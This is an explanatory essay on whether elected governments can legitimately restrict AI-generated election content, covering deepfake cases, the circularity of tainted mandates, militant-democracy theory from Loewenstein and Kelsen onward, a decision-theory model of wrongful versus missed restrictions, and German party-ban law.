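# Can elected governments legitimately restrict AI that may corrupt elections?

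## Why AI poses a special problem for elected regulators

A newly elected parliament is about to vote on a bill to restrict synthetic media (images, sound and video made or altered with artificial intelligence, or AI) in election campaigns. The campaign that elected it was full of such material. Some members may owe their seats to it, but nobody can say which ones, and every member will vote on the bill.

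In the United States, political advertisers had spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated ads by 11 October 2026, according to a Wesleyan Media Project count in Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). Chris Walker's *Dem Candidate Sends “Cease and Desist” Order to Republican Over Deepfake Ads* (2026) reports that Derrick Van Orden, a Republican member of the House of Representatives, ran deepfake ads against the Democrat Rebecca Cooke, who sent a legal demand that the ads stop. A deepfake is realistic synthetic audio, image or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Any federal law against such ads would need the votes of Van Orden's colleagues.

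Regulators in a democracy draw their authority from elections. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound on request, might affect who wins them, because campaigns consist largely of words and pictures. Lawyers and political theorists therefore face the question of whether a government can legitimately restrict a technology that may have helped put it in office. This question hardly arises for other technologies. Governments' right to regulate aircraft and medicines is not in doubt, for example, because faults in these products do not change who sits in parliament.

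### What an election gives a regulator

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a descriptive and a normative use of the word "legitimacy". In the descriptive use, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a government is legitimate if people believe it has the right to rule. In the normative use, it is legitimate if it really has that right. Democratic legitimacy here is normative, meaning that citizens ought to obey a government or regulator because its power comes from their own free and fair choice. A campaign full of fakes can leave the public wrong about whether a government has the right to rule. A government may win honestly and face a public convinced that AI stole the election, or win by a deception that nobody notices and enjoy full confidence.

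Voters rarely choose a regulator directly. Strøm, Müller and Bergman (2003), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, describe four stages of delegation: voters delegate power to members of parliament, parliament to a prime minister, the prime minister to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Those who receive power are accountable to those who delegated it, who can in principle dismiss them.

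German constitutional lawyers have worked out an unusually strict version of this. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, says that all state authority comes from the people. The Federal Constitutional Court infers from this that an "unbroken chain of legitimation" must connect the people to every official who takes binding decisions. Becker explains in *The Principle of Democracy* that this legitimation has a personal and a factual part. For the personal part, someone closer to parliament must have appointed the official, and the line of appointments must lead back to a minister who answers to parliament. For the factual part, the official's powers must rest on a statute. Strength in one part can partly make up for weakness in the other, so an official many appointments away from parliament may still take binding decisions if a detailed statute leaves little discretion.

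Agencies that take no instructions from ministers fit poorly into this scheme. The Constitutional Court nevertheless accepted one such agency in 2019, the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks in the euro area. According to the German financial supervisor BaFin, the court reasoned that the board's appointment procedure, its duty to account for its work and scrutiny by courts ensured "sufficient democratic control".

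All of this assumes that voters freely chose the parliament. If they did not, a detailed statute cannot solve the problem, because the same parliament writes the statute. The problem is smaller for an official appointed under an earlier parliament, whose power comes from an earlier election.

### Fair procedure and good decisions

How far a misleading campaign weakens that first link depends on why elections confer authority. Pure proceduralists hold that any decision made through a fair democratic process is legitimate, whatever its quality. They argue that citizens disagree deeply about what a good decision would be, so legitimacy can depend only on the fairness of the process. On this view, a badly informed electorate still gives a valid mandate, and AI undermines that mandate only if it made the contest unequal, for instance because one candidate had no chance to answer a fake.

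The philosopher David Estlund objects that fairness alone cannot make a procedure legitimate, since flipping a coin is fair too. He requires a procedure that people of every reasonable outlook could accept as better than chance at reaching good decisions, and as the best or nearly the best such procedure. His test applies to the procedure and allows some bad results, so a single deceived electorate would not void a mandate, and AI would have to push the reliability of elections in general down towards that of a coin flip.

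The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends democracy on the ground that it brings many perspectives to a problem, and that a diverse group can do better than a group of experts. Her argument would be weaker if most voters learned about politics from the same few AI systems, even fairly accurate ones. In *Democratic Legitimacy*, the philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that the democratic process itself must be politically and epistemically fair, which means roughly that citizens take part as equals both in power and in the exchange of knowledge. In later work she adds that legitimacy also depends on how decision-makers respond to evidence of what there is most reason to do. If that is right, a regulator with a doubtful mandate can gain some legitimacy by acting on good evidence, though hardly enough to replace an election.

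The Condorcet jury theorem suggests how even a small disturbance could matter to those who care about the quality of electoral decisions. Suppose that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter independently picks the correct one with probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the probability of a correct majority rises towards certainty as the electorate grows; if *p* is below one half, it falls towards zero. With 10,001 voters, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time when *p* = 0.51, but only about 2 percent of the time when *p* = 0.49. Elections seldom have one correct answer, so the theorem does not predict their results. A fake that millions of people see on the same evening also violates the assumption of independence, because it makes them err together, and a larger electorate then no longer cancels out individual mistakes.

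The conditions at stake here are the epistemic foundations of democracy, meaning whatever lets citizens form and exchange reasonably informed judgements before they vote. Schulz (2026), in *Epistemische Grundlagen der Demokratie*, distinguishes the constitutive claim that democracy cannot exist without these conditions from the instrumental claim that democracy produces good decisions. Theories of democracy differ considerably in how much knowledge they require of voters. The economist Joseph Schumpeter requires them only to judge between competing leaders, while Jürgen Habermas expects them to weigh arguments and revise their views. A campaign that is acceptable by Schumpeter's standard might therefore be ruinous by Habermas's, and Schulz concludes that anyone who defends a reform on epistemic grounds must disclose which theory of democracy they rely on.

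### How AI may damage public knowledge

Impersonation is the most visible harm. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the liberal party leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a journalist. Giovanola (2026) stresses in *AI and Democratic Citizenship* that the recording appeared during the electoral silence, the pause in campaigning before a vote, when a rebuttal was next to impossible. Other cases are less clear. Tuquero (2026) reported in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* that a conservative nonprofit in Texas released AI-generated ads that skewed the Senate candidate's words and positions. Attack ads distorted candidates' words and positions long before AI, and anyone drafting a ban must decide when a distorted quotation becomes a fake.

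AI can persuade people in conversation without any faked material. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people who believed conspiracy theories, such as that the American government plotted the attacks of 11 September 2001, exchanged three rounds of messages with a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. Their belief weakened, and the change could last two months. The experimenters used the technique against falsehoods, but a campaign could use it to spread them in private exchanges that no opponent sees.

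Content that is easy to produce can also do damage through its quantity, even if no single story convinces many people. Before the German federal election of February 2025, the influence operation Storm-1516 set up more than 100 fake German-language news sites, partly with the help of AI, and used them to spread deepfakes and invented stories about politicians. Giovanola worries that there will be more plausible but unreliable material than journalists, parties and public bodies can check.

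Reliance on chatbots for political information could affect elections even if nobody intends harm. Summerfield and colleagues reviewed studies in which language models answered multiple-choice political questions. Models that developers had further trained to avoid toxic or illegal output tended towards progressive and libertarian answers. In ordinary conversation the same kind of system mostly gave balanced replies, so the lean is probably weaker in normal use than in the questionnaires. But even a weak bias could shift the distribution of opinion once enough people ask the same system about candidates. People also tend to defer to automated answers even when they have reason to doubt them, a habit that psychologists call automation bias.

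Finally, people may stop trusting genuine evidence. In October 2026, Democrats in Oregon denounced a viral video of a local candidate as a deepfake, but the evidence for that accusation did not hold up, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026). Once fakes are common, a politician can plausibly dismiss an authentic recording as fake, an advantage scholars call the liar's dividend. Experts fear that voters will doubt real evidence as well as believe fakes, Josephine Walker reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026).

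For a regulator, the practical difference between these harms is the evidence they leave. An impersonation is a file that an expert can examine, with a victim and a date. A flood of fake sites shows up in patterns of registration and posting. Private persuasion and everyday reliance on chatbots leave very little that an election court could inspect. Schulz argues that much of what is called disinformation is a problem of spread more than of truth, so governments can act on amplification and the authenticity of accounts without judging what is true. Such rules are content-neutral, meaning they govern conduct, systems or disclosure regardless of what anyone says. Schulz also concedes that the effects of disinformation are far less clear than public debate assumes, which should make regulators cautious about their diagnosis.

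### The circularity problem

If AI has corrupted the election that gave a regulator its mandate, the mandate to act against AI is in doubt. This circularity problem causes trouble even when corruption is only suspected, because the losing side can then treat every restriction as the work of people who should not be in office.

Two dangers follow, self-entrenchment and paralysis. Self-entrenchment occurs when officeholders use powers meant to protect democracy to stay in office. A majority might define manipulation to cover its rivals' methods but not its own, and Marcia (2026), in *Digital Militant Democracy*, warns that tools for protecting elections may later be used to silence the opposition. Paralysis occurs when regulators fail to act against a real threat because proof, agreement or legal authority comes too late or never. Slovakia's authorities, for example, had only two days to act.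 Sitting members who benefit from synthetic ads also have a motive to delay. Safeguards against one danger tend to worsen the other, since requiring more proof and wider agreement restrains a self-serving incumbent but slows an honest regulator just as much.

Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the political rights of those who would use them to abolish democracy. Governments have applied it mainly to parties. Some lawyers now try to apply it to AI because digital manipulation, like an anti-democratic party, may undermine free choice while leaving the formal rules of voting intact. Critics say incumbents could easily abuse the doctrine.

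### Five questions for any restriction

Marcia finds that national electoral law is unprepared on basic points, including which institution should identify serious interference and what should happen once it does. Any restriction on AI in elections has to specify who decides, when, on what evidence, against whom, and how the decision can be reversed.

The decision may lie with a parliament, a minister, a court or a guarantor institution. A guarantor institution is a public body, such as an electoral commission, that protects a constitutional good independently of the government of the day. Some constitutions give opposition parties a say in choosing the members of such bodies, which makes it easier for the losers to accept their rulings. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2026) cautions that independence alone is no guarantee. Courts are independent too, but Marcia doubts that judges have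 the technical expertise to tell spontaneous political talk from coordinated manipulation.

The timing of a restriction determines what decision-makers know about who stands to win or lose. Lawmakers enact an advance rule before a campaign, and it applies to every competitor alike. An after-the-fact intervention comes once a particular party, candidate or result is known, as when Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024. Advance rules are harder to aim at an opponent, but lawmakers have to foresee the threat.

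Proof that content is fake seldom shows who made it. Marcia, for example, imagines a party that circulates a deepfake of itself to provoke chaos or force a court to intervene. It is also unclear how serious a threat must be to justify restrictions. Under German law's potentiality test, the constitutional court can ban a party only if it has some real prospect of achieving its anti-democratic aims. There is no settled equivalent for AI, though possible measures include the number of voters reached and the amount of false material in circulation.

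The burden a restriction places on political freedom differs greatly depending on whether it falls on a candidate, a party, a platform or the company that supplies the AI system. Lawyers assess that burden under the principle of proportionality, which requires a restriction to serve a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary, and not do more harm than good. The most drastic measures must usually also be a last resort (*ultima ratio*), allowed only when milder ones cannot work.

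Part of the reason is that some decisions are hard to reverse. A platform can restore a video within minutes of a successful appeal, and a statute can have an expiry date, but banning a party removes from parliament the people most likely to vote to lift the ban.

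## The arguments for and against democratic self-defence

In the 1930s, when much of Europe was abandoning constitutional government, lawyers developed the main positions on whether a democracy may restrict its own opponents. Writers on AI and elections now borrow from them.

### Loewenstein's case for militancy

*Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (Loewenstein, 1937) made the term "militant democracy" widely known. Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who had left for the United States after Hitler took power, wanted to explain why fascist movements were growing in such different countries. He found the usual explanations inadequate because Belgium had no thwarted national ambitions, France had long experience of self-government, and the economic depression was easing, yet both countries had strong fascist movements. He concluded that fascism was a technique for winning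 and keeping power, with hardly any ideas behind it. Its leaders repeated and exaggerated simple messages, directed discontent at targets such as Jews and bankers, and hid the calculation from the crowds they stirred up.

Loewenstein called the mechanism of democracy a Trojan horse. In his account, fascist parties used free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament to discredit the system that gave them these things, and democrats who believed in equal treatment felt unable to withhold them.

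His main example was the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that collapsed in 1933. Parliament passed a law to protect the republic after the murder of the foreign minister Walther Rathenau in 1922, but Bavaria defied it and hostile courts weakened it. After the election of September 1930, no constitutional amendment against the extremists could pass without their votes. A ban on political uniforms in the spring of 1932 lasted less than two months. The deadlock of 1930 resembles the circularity problem, since an election had given the people who threatened the system a veto over its defence, although nobody doubted that voters had really chosen them.

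Loewenstein thought democracies had to rely on legislation, because constitutional government can appeal only to reason and so could not answer with emotional propaganda of its own. He recalled that democracies had suspended constitutional principles during the First World War with few serious objections, and he wanted them to do so again, "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

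Loewenstein also considered the objection that no law can suppress an idea. Germany had outlawed socialist activity from 1878 to 1890, and the Social Democrats came back. He replied that socialism was an idea, while fascism was only a technique, which a state can defeat once it recognises it. But in the same essay he lists beliefs that fascist movements shared almost everywhere, among them antisemitism, hatred of Marxism and the leadership principle, and this weakens his reply. If fascism was partly an idea, banning its methods would not have been enough.

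### What the democracies of the 1930s did

Loewenstein (1937), in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, sorts the laws that European democracies had passed against extremists into fourteen groups. Several dealt with force, including treason, firearms and the private armies of political parties. Others allowed governments to dissolve subversive parties, took seats away from their members, banned political uniforms, kept civil servants out of extremist politics or set up a political police. Some countries also restricted speech by punishing incitement against sections of the population, insults to republican institutions or praise for political criminals, and Czechoslovakia and Finland made it an offence to spread false rumours. Loewenstein thought speech was perhaps the hardest problem, and he admitted that the line between unlawful slander and justified criticism was very unclear.

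Most of these laws set out rules in advance, in general terms. When the Swiss government proposed in 1936 to outlaw the Communist Party by name, public outcry turned the bill into a general ban on subversive movements. But general wording offered limited protection. The Finnish, Latvian and Lithuanian statutes did not single out the far left, yet everybody knew they were aimed at communists.

The last of the fourteen groups concerned subversion from abroad. Fascist governments were sending propaganda, speakers and money into neighbouring democracies. Several states responded by banning foreign party organisations, foreign agitators or anti-democratic newspapers from abroad. Loewenstein saw no apparent way to stop foreign radio stations, and believed that no state could cut off money that reached a movement through private individuals. Both problems now have online equivalents.

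Later theorists mostly set the foreign threat aside because they assumed that a state's right to defend itself against foreign violence raised no comparable difficulty. Lai, in *From Content to Structure in Democratic Self-Defense*, replies that covert online manipulation involves little violence and is so mixed with citizens' own speech that countering it easily burdens those citizens too. Lai would therefore regulate data, AI systems and platform behaviour instead of content.

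Loewenstein's examples support his case less well than he believed. Finland is the best of them. Its government used the laws that had crushed the communists against the Lapuans, a semi-fascist movement that attempted an uprising, and the country remained a democracy. In Estonia, a movement modelled on the Nazis had pushed through a constitution with a very strong president. President Päts then used those powers to ban the movement and ruled through a single government party. Loewenstein described this as preserving democracy by undemocratic methods and expected it to be temporary, but free party competition did not return before the Soviet Union occupied Estonia in 1940.

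The Austrian chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss also began by outlawing subversive movements of all kinds, in May 1933. Nine months later he crushed the Socialists, who were loyal to the constitution, and set up a one-party state. Loewenstein condemned him but offered no test that would have distinguished the Austrian government from the Finnish one when each took up its powers. Loewenstein's closing definition of democracy relies on "disciplined authority, by liberal-minded men", and he says little about what should happen if the men in charge are not liberal-minded.

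### Kelsen's refusal

The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen had rejected this approach in 1932, in the essay *Verteidigung der Demokratie* ("Defence of Democracy"). He wrote that a democracy that asserts itself against the will of the majority, perhaps by force, is no longer a democracy. He said its supporters should stay loyal to their flag even as the ship goes down, and hope that the idea of freedom will return. Kelsen recognised the danger, since he thought democracy defended itself less than any other form of government, and he kept to his position after the Nazis had persecuted him.

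*The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (Baume and Ragazzoni, 2026) traces this refusal to four parts of Kelsen's theory. Kelsen was a relativist, in the sense that he thought human judgements of value and fact were always fallible, so the state had no basis for ranking political opinions. He concluded that only a majority could justify imposing laws on people who disagreed with them. He expected majorities and minorities to moderate each other through compromise. Finally, he thought every political conviction should be free to compete for public support, because open discussion makes compromise possible and lets people express political emotions that a dictatorship represses.

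He would tolerate only the peaceful expression of opinion, so the state could still stop a coup. He conceded that spreading an idea may be hard to distinguish from preparing a revolution, and thought democracy must accept that risk. Baume and Ragazzoni see this as one of the main weaknesses of his position, since words can do serious harm. They also doubt that majorities compromise as naturally as he supposed, especially with religious or linguistic minorities that have no prospect of winning.

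*Democratic equality and militant democracy* discusses a related objection, that militancy violates political equality by giving some citizens fewer political rights than others.

Kelsen defended the right of a majority to decide badly, and that right seems to depend on the decision being the majority's own. A voter who acts on a recording forged with AI has hardly exercised that right. But Kelsen's relativism extends to judgements of fact, so he would have distrusted any authority with the power to decide which political claims are true. A ban on forged recordings is easier to reconcile with his view than a ban on false claims, because experts can often establish whether a recording is genuine without taking a political position.

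### Popper and Rawls on tolerating the intolerant

The philosophers Karl Popper and John Rawls took positions between those of Loewenstein and Kelsen. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper described a "paradox of tolerance", in which a society that tolerates the intolerant without limit eventually loses its tolerance. He added that suppressing intolerant philosophies would be most unwise as long as rational argument and public opinion can keep them in check, although people often quote the paradox to justify censorship. He defended the use of force only against movements that refuse argument, forbid their followers to listen to it and answer it with violence.

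Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that an intolerant group may not complain if others do not tolerate it, since a person can complain only about violations of principles that he accepts himself. But he held that others may limit the group's freedom only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security, or that of free institutions, is in danger. He was also optimistic that a group which enjoys equal liberty under a stable constitution will tend to become more tolerant.

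Popper and Rawls both make restricting the intolerant depend on an estimate of danger, which raises the problem of who should make that estimate. Both also have in mind people who reject argument or tolerance. Many people who make deceptive AI videos simply want their candidate to win under the existing rules, so the two philosophers' reasons for restriction do not obviously apply to them.

### Modern critics and defenders

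Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman revived Kelsen's position, without his relativism, in a 2017 article. Baume and Ragazzoni set out the article's three objections to democratic self-defence. First, self-government involves some political risk, and the measures taken against a threat must not be more dangerous than the threat itself. Second, the choice of who counts as an enemy of democracy is arbitrary, because a democratic vote presupposes that somebody has already settled who belongs to the voting public. Third, officials with the power to exclude enemies can also use it to exclude ordinary rivals, and so harm democracy as its enemies would.

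Against the second objection, Baume and Ragazzoni cite a Swiss referendum of February 2020, in which a majority voted to extend the country's anti-racism law to discrimination based on sexual orientation. They conclude that democratic procedures can draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable speech. But the referendum restricted what people may say, and everyone affected could still vote and stand for office. It is therefore better evidence for rules on conduct, such as a ban on impersonating candidates, than for party bans. Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman themselves would rather prohibit certain acts than exclude certain actors.

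Alexander Kirshner's *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014) is a more cautious defence. He holds that anti-democrats have a claim to participate like everyone else, because political decisions affect their interests too. He thinks a state may intervene once they interfere with other people's participation, and only to restore it. Ghorayeb's *Antidemocratic Participation Revisited* describes an example that Kirshner approves of. The far-right British National Party refused to admit non-white members, and Britain's equality commission took legal action, arguing that non-white constituents could not rely on such a party to represent them. The action changed the party's direction without removing it from the ballot.

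Ghorayeb goes further, arguing that excluding a candidate need not contradict democracy, since the right to participate does not cover attempts to strip others of political rights. But she doubts that exclusion is wise, because feared candidates often turn out to be less dangerous in office and governments can stretch the definition of an anti-democrat. The philosopher Brian Kogelmann replied that exclusion itself violates the principle of equal influence it is supposed to protect.

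Rijpkema's Dutch dissertation on militant democracy, *Weerbare democratie* (2015), builds on a 1936 lecture by the Dutch constitutional lawyer George van den Bergh. Van den Bergh observed that voters can reverse every democratic decision except the decision to abolish democracy, which leaves them no peaceful way to change their minds. Rijpkema concludes that a state may defend democracy's capacity to correct itself, which depends on regular elections, political competition and free speech. He prefers this justification to one based on a longer list of fundamental values because it is narrower and so harder to abuse.

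Democracy's capacity for self-correction is also a useful standard for judging AI rules. Large-scale deception could impair it if voters no longer know what their government has done. A broad ban on political AI content could also impair it if the ban kept voters from hearing the government's critics.

In Rijpkema's theory, a ban on a newly founded party comes too early, and one imposed as the votes are being counted probably comes too late to work. In between, the state should wait until the danger exceeds the harm a ban would do to democracy. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller has identified a practical paradox, which Schupmann also discusses: countries that can use militant democracy usually do not need it, and countries that need it usually can no longer use it. By 1932 the Nazis had 37 percent of the vote. Müller does not oppose militant democracy, but he regards Kelsen's worry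 that governments will come to resemble the enemies they fight as a genuine paradox.

Schupmann, also a political theorist, sees militant democracy as a constitutional design that combines principles no majority can amend, limits on political rights and a constitutional court with final authority. A 2024 essay on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, defends a similar view. It argues that human rights, the separation of powers and the rule of law are as essential to democracy as majority votes. It concludes that states should disqualify anti-democrats as soon as they show their intentions, since a marginal party is much easier to stop than a popular one. Acting that early answers Müller's paradox, but it is also when the evidence is thinnest and the risk of a mistake is highest.

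Researchers disagree about whether party bans work. Rijpkema cites findings by the political scientist Tim Bale that the successors of two banned parties, Refah in Turkey and Vlaams Blok in Belgium, were less anti-democratic than the originals. Baume and Ragazzoni cite other studies, which found that excluding extremist parties did more harm than good and that including them did more to moderate them. A handful of party bans in very different countries is too little evidence to settle the question.

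In *Democratising militant democracy?*, Nitzschner welcomes the narrower modern theories but thinks they share a bias towards existing institutions. Once a state has decided which institutions embody the democratic minimum, it may treat any proposal to replace them as an attack. *Citizens as Militant Democrats* addresses the old charge that militant democracy is elitist and uncomfortably close to rule by experts. That charge would have some force against a body of specialists that decided which AI-generated messages voters may see.

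The American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely did not write about militant democracy, but his *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) suggests a way round some of these difficulties. Ely thought judges should normally leave the choice of political values to elected politicians, but should step in when the political process breaks down, either because those in power block the channels through which others could replace them or because a majority persistently shuts out a minority. He compared the judge to a referee, who penalises a team for breaking the rules but does not intervene just because the wrong team has scored. On this approach, a court could strike down a deepfake law that exempted the government's own advertisements, whichever party the court expected to benefit.

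Critics such as the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe objected that judges cannot say what a fair process is without relying on their own values. AI raises this difficulty because a court would have to decide whether a misleading video is a fault in the process or just a bad argument within it.

### The circularity argument and four replies

Stated in full, the circularity problem looks like this:

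1. A regulator may restrict AI only if it has democratic legitimacy.
2. A regulator's democratic legitimacy comes from the most recent election.
3. An election confers legitimacy only if voters could choose freely and on a reasonably informed basis.
4. If AI is dangerous enough to justify the restriction, it has probably already prevented voters from choosing in that way.
5. So whenever AI is dangerous enough to justify the restriction, the regulator probably lacks the legitimacy to impose it.

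The argument also implies that a parliament elected after a misleading campaign has no right to pass a budget or a criminal law, which few people would accept. But campaign laws are a special case, because the members of parliament who pass them are setting the rules for their own re-election. Even a perfectly elected parliament has this conflict of interest, and none of the four replies below removes it.

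The most obvious reply is that premise 3 ignores degrees of corruption. Every campaign contains some lies, and if a few false advertisements voided an election, no government would ever have been legitimate. This reply works well when the result is clear. If a party won by ten percentage points and the fakes reached one voter in a hundred, its mandate is safe. The reply works less well in a close contest, because each seat is won or lost outright and a small deception can decide who holds a majority. Someone must also judge how much corruption is too much. The reply does support a sliding scale, on which a government with a doubtful mandate may pass modest and temporary rules but should not ban its rivals.

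Another reply to premise 4 is that a mandate can predate the harm. Officials appointed by an earlier parliament have such a mandate, and so does a parliament that foresees a danger which hardly affected its own election. A statute can also outlast the majority that passed it, as the Finnish laws did. But the nationalists and liberals could pass those laws only because the Lapuans had intimidated the communists, and the state later used the laws against the Lapuans themselves. A law with a tainted origin can thus turn out to serve democracy, though nobody could have counted on it. Mandates also lose value with time, because appointments expire and older statutes do not cover newer techniques.

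A third group of defenders denies premise 2 and says that authority comes from the constitution, not from the last election. This is the position of Schupmann and the OUPblog essay, and it fits countries whose constitutions set out in advance who may restrict political rights and on what grounds. But constitutions rarely mention synthetic media, so judges would have to derive detailed rules from general phrases such as "free elections", and in most countries elected politicians help choose those judges. The constitution also needs a democratic origin. A founding vote held before generative AI existed cannot have been corrupted by it, but it binds voters who never took part, which is close to the bias towards existing institutions that Nitzschner criticises.

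The last reply concerns what should follow from the conclusion, not the premises. If the regulator holds back, platform owners, AI companies, wealthy campaigners and foreign governments will decide what voters see, and nobody elected them either. Inaction is therefore not neutral, but this does not give the regulator authority, because one party's lack of a mandate does not create a mandate for another. Kelsen might have added that a platform can influence voters but cannot compel them, whereas a regulator can fine or imprison people. On its own, the reply would also justify restricting newspapers, since their owners are unelected too, so it needs evidence that the private power in question is doing serious damage.

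Together, the replies defeat the argument as a general objection to elected governments regulating AI. They give the most support to rules that are made in advance, apply to everyone, come from more than one source of authority and are easy to repeal. They give the least support to a government that intervenes after the fact when its own victory is in dispute, because its mandate does not predate the harm and its margin of victory may be too small for an appeal to degrees to work.

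### Where the comparison with parties fails

Writers who extend militant democracy to AI rely on a real resemblance between automated persuasion and fascism. Loewenstein described fascism as a method that exploited open debate, depended on repetition and hid its calculations from the audience. Automated persuasion works in much the same way. Simon argues in *Old Ghosts in the Age of AI* that technology that interferes with the democratic process threatens democracy in a way that parallels totalitarianism, even though AI appears ideologically neutral.

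Restricting AI is easier to justify than banning a party because a ban takes away citizens' right to stand for office, and an AI system has no such right. Restricting the system itself therefore does not cause the democratic loss that Kirshner and Rijpkema see in excluding someone. Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman's objection is also weaker here, because a rule on synthetic media does not decide who belongs to the political community. The rule must still separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion, though, and that line can be arbitrary too.

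Most of the other differences make restriction harder. Loewenstein's measures assumed an opponent who meant to destroy democracy, and courts can look for that intention in a party's programme or its leaders' speeches. A chatbot that gives slightly slanted answers has no programme, and its developer may have had no such intention. The German potentiality test is also hard to apply, because a chatbot has no anti-democratic aims that it might achieve. AI is also a general tool that most parties use, including the governing one. Simon notes that the people who would regulate these tools have free access to them, whereas Loewenstein's democrats had no such access to the fascist militias.

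People who use AI also have rights. A volunteer who makes a satirical video with an image generator is expressing a political opinion, and the people who watch it have an interest in receiving that opinion. A strict rule might also favour incumbents if it deprived poorly funded challengers of a cheap way to make advertisements, although this depends on how the parties spend their money.

Kuo (2026), in *The State of (Militant) Democracy*, doubts that militant democracy is needed here. Governments can regulate disinformation without declaring anyone an enemy, and courts can already review such rules for proportionality. Kuo fears that the language of militant democracy will lead judges to scrutinise restrictions less strictly, because the survival of democracy always seems to outweigh a particular speaker's rights. That is a good reason to keep the ordinary tests for any law on AI in elections,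 and to use militant democracy mainly for its lessons about abuse.

### Weighing two kinds of error

A government deciding whether to restrict something may restrict what is harmless or leave a real threat alone. A simple model from decision theory makes the trade-off explicit. Let *A* be the harm of a wrongful restriction, *H* the harm of an unchecked threat and *p* the probability that the threat is real. For simplicity, suppose that a justified restriction works completely and that leaving a harmless thing alone causes no harm.

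A government that restricts is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*A*. A government that waits has an expected harm of *pH*. Restricting is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *H*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* is 2, *H* is 8, and there is a 30 percent chance that the threat is real. The threshold is 2/10, or 0.20, so the government should act even though the threat is probably not real. If the measure is hard to reverse, like a party ban, and this raises *A* to 6, the threshold becomes 6/14, or about 0.43, and the government should not adopt it.

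The model also shows why Müller's paradox is so troublesome. If a restriction prevents only a fraction *e* of the harm, the threshold is *A* / (*A* + *eH*). With *A* at 2 and *H* at 8, the required probability is 0.33 for a measure that prevents half the harm, and 0.71 for one that comes so late that it prevents only a tenth. While a government waits for better evidence, the required probability may rise faster than its confidence. This is a reason not to treat every restriction as a last resort. It makes sense to reserve party bans until milder measures have failed, but a labelling rule that begins after the campaign is over has no value.

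There is no established value for *p*. In *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*, Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025) reviewed research on "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to change the attitudes of whole populations through manipulative communication. They found the evidence of harm inconclusive, including the newer evidence on generative AI. In their view, only the precautionary principle, which allows action before there is conclusive proof, could justify state intervention, and any measure would need to have a basis in law and be strictly proportionate. In the model's terms, a government that does not know *p* should choose measures with a small *A*. If *A* is 0.5, for instance, the threshold falls to about 0.06.

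The formula's weakness is that the people who estimate its inputs have a stake in the answer, so it can justify either self-entrenchment or inaction. An incumbent whose rival benefits from AI videos has a reason to exaggerate *p*. He may also understate *A*, because the opposition suffers most from a wrongful restriction, and an *A* of 0.5 justifies a party ban as easily as a labelling rule. An incumbent who owes his seat to such videos has the opposite motive. If he sets *H* at 1 and leaves *A* at 2, the threshold is 0.67, and he can do nothing while appearing careful.

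One remedy is to take the estimate away from those with most to gain. Rijpkema proposes that an authority at some distance from politics request a party ban, courts at more than one level decide on it, and a supranational court review the decision. A guarantor institution could do similar work for rules on AI, though politicians usually choose its members. Olsen's *Between Militant Democracy and Citizen Vigilantism* proposes assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, which would draw up democratic standards for parties and publicly criticise those that fall short. Their members would have followed the same campaign as other voters and could be just as mistaken about it, but most would have no seat to defend. Because the assemblies could only criticise, a court or parliament would still have to decide on any binding restriction.

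## Germany: party bans under the Basic Law

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, gives a single court the power to ban a political party. Politicians have asked the court to ban parties whose support ranged from 11 percent of the vote in one state to a fraction of a percent nationally. They are now debating whether to seek a ban on a party that won 20.8 percent of the national vote in 2025 and has led a state government since 8 December 2026. None of the decided cases involved AI, but they span more than seventy years and show what happens when a democracy tries to remove a competitor from its elections through the courts.

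### How a ban works

The Weimar constitution of 1919 treated parties with suspicion, as representatives of particular interests. The Basic Law instead gave them a privileged position, which *Mixed Signals of Europeanization* counts among the decisive differences between the two constitutions. Article 21 allows anyone to found a party, but a party is unconstitutional if, because of its aims or the behaviour of its adherents, it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order" or to endanger the existence of the Federal Republic.

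This order is much narrower than the constitution as a whole. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017), it consists only of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Democracy here means that all citizens can take part in politics as equals and that the state answers to them. The rule of law means that the state obeys the law, that independent courts check it and that only the state may use force. A party that wants to restore the monarchy or merge the sixteen states into one therefore cannot be banned for that.

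The Bundestag (the elected parliament), the Bundesrat (the chamber of state governments) and the federal government can each apply for a ban on a national party. A state government can apply on its own only against a party whose organisation is confined to that state. Most lawyers think that the three federal bodies may choose whether to apply, so even a plainly unconstitutional party may never face a case.

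Only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party. Ordinary associations have less protection, because an interior minister can ban them, as *12 Thesen zum NPD Urteil* explains. Ministers compete with other parties for votes, which is a good reason not to let them decide on party bans. Until the court has ruled, a party can stand for election, hire public halls and collect state funding like any other. Lawyers call this the party privilege. It does not prevent the domestic intelligence service from watching the party.

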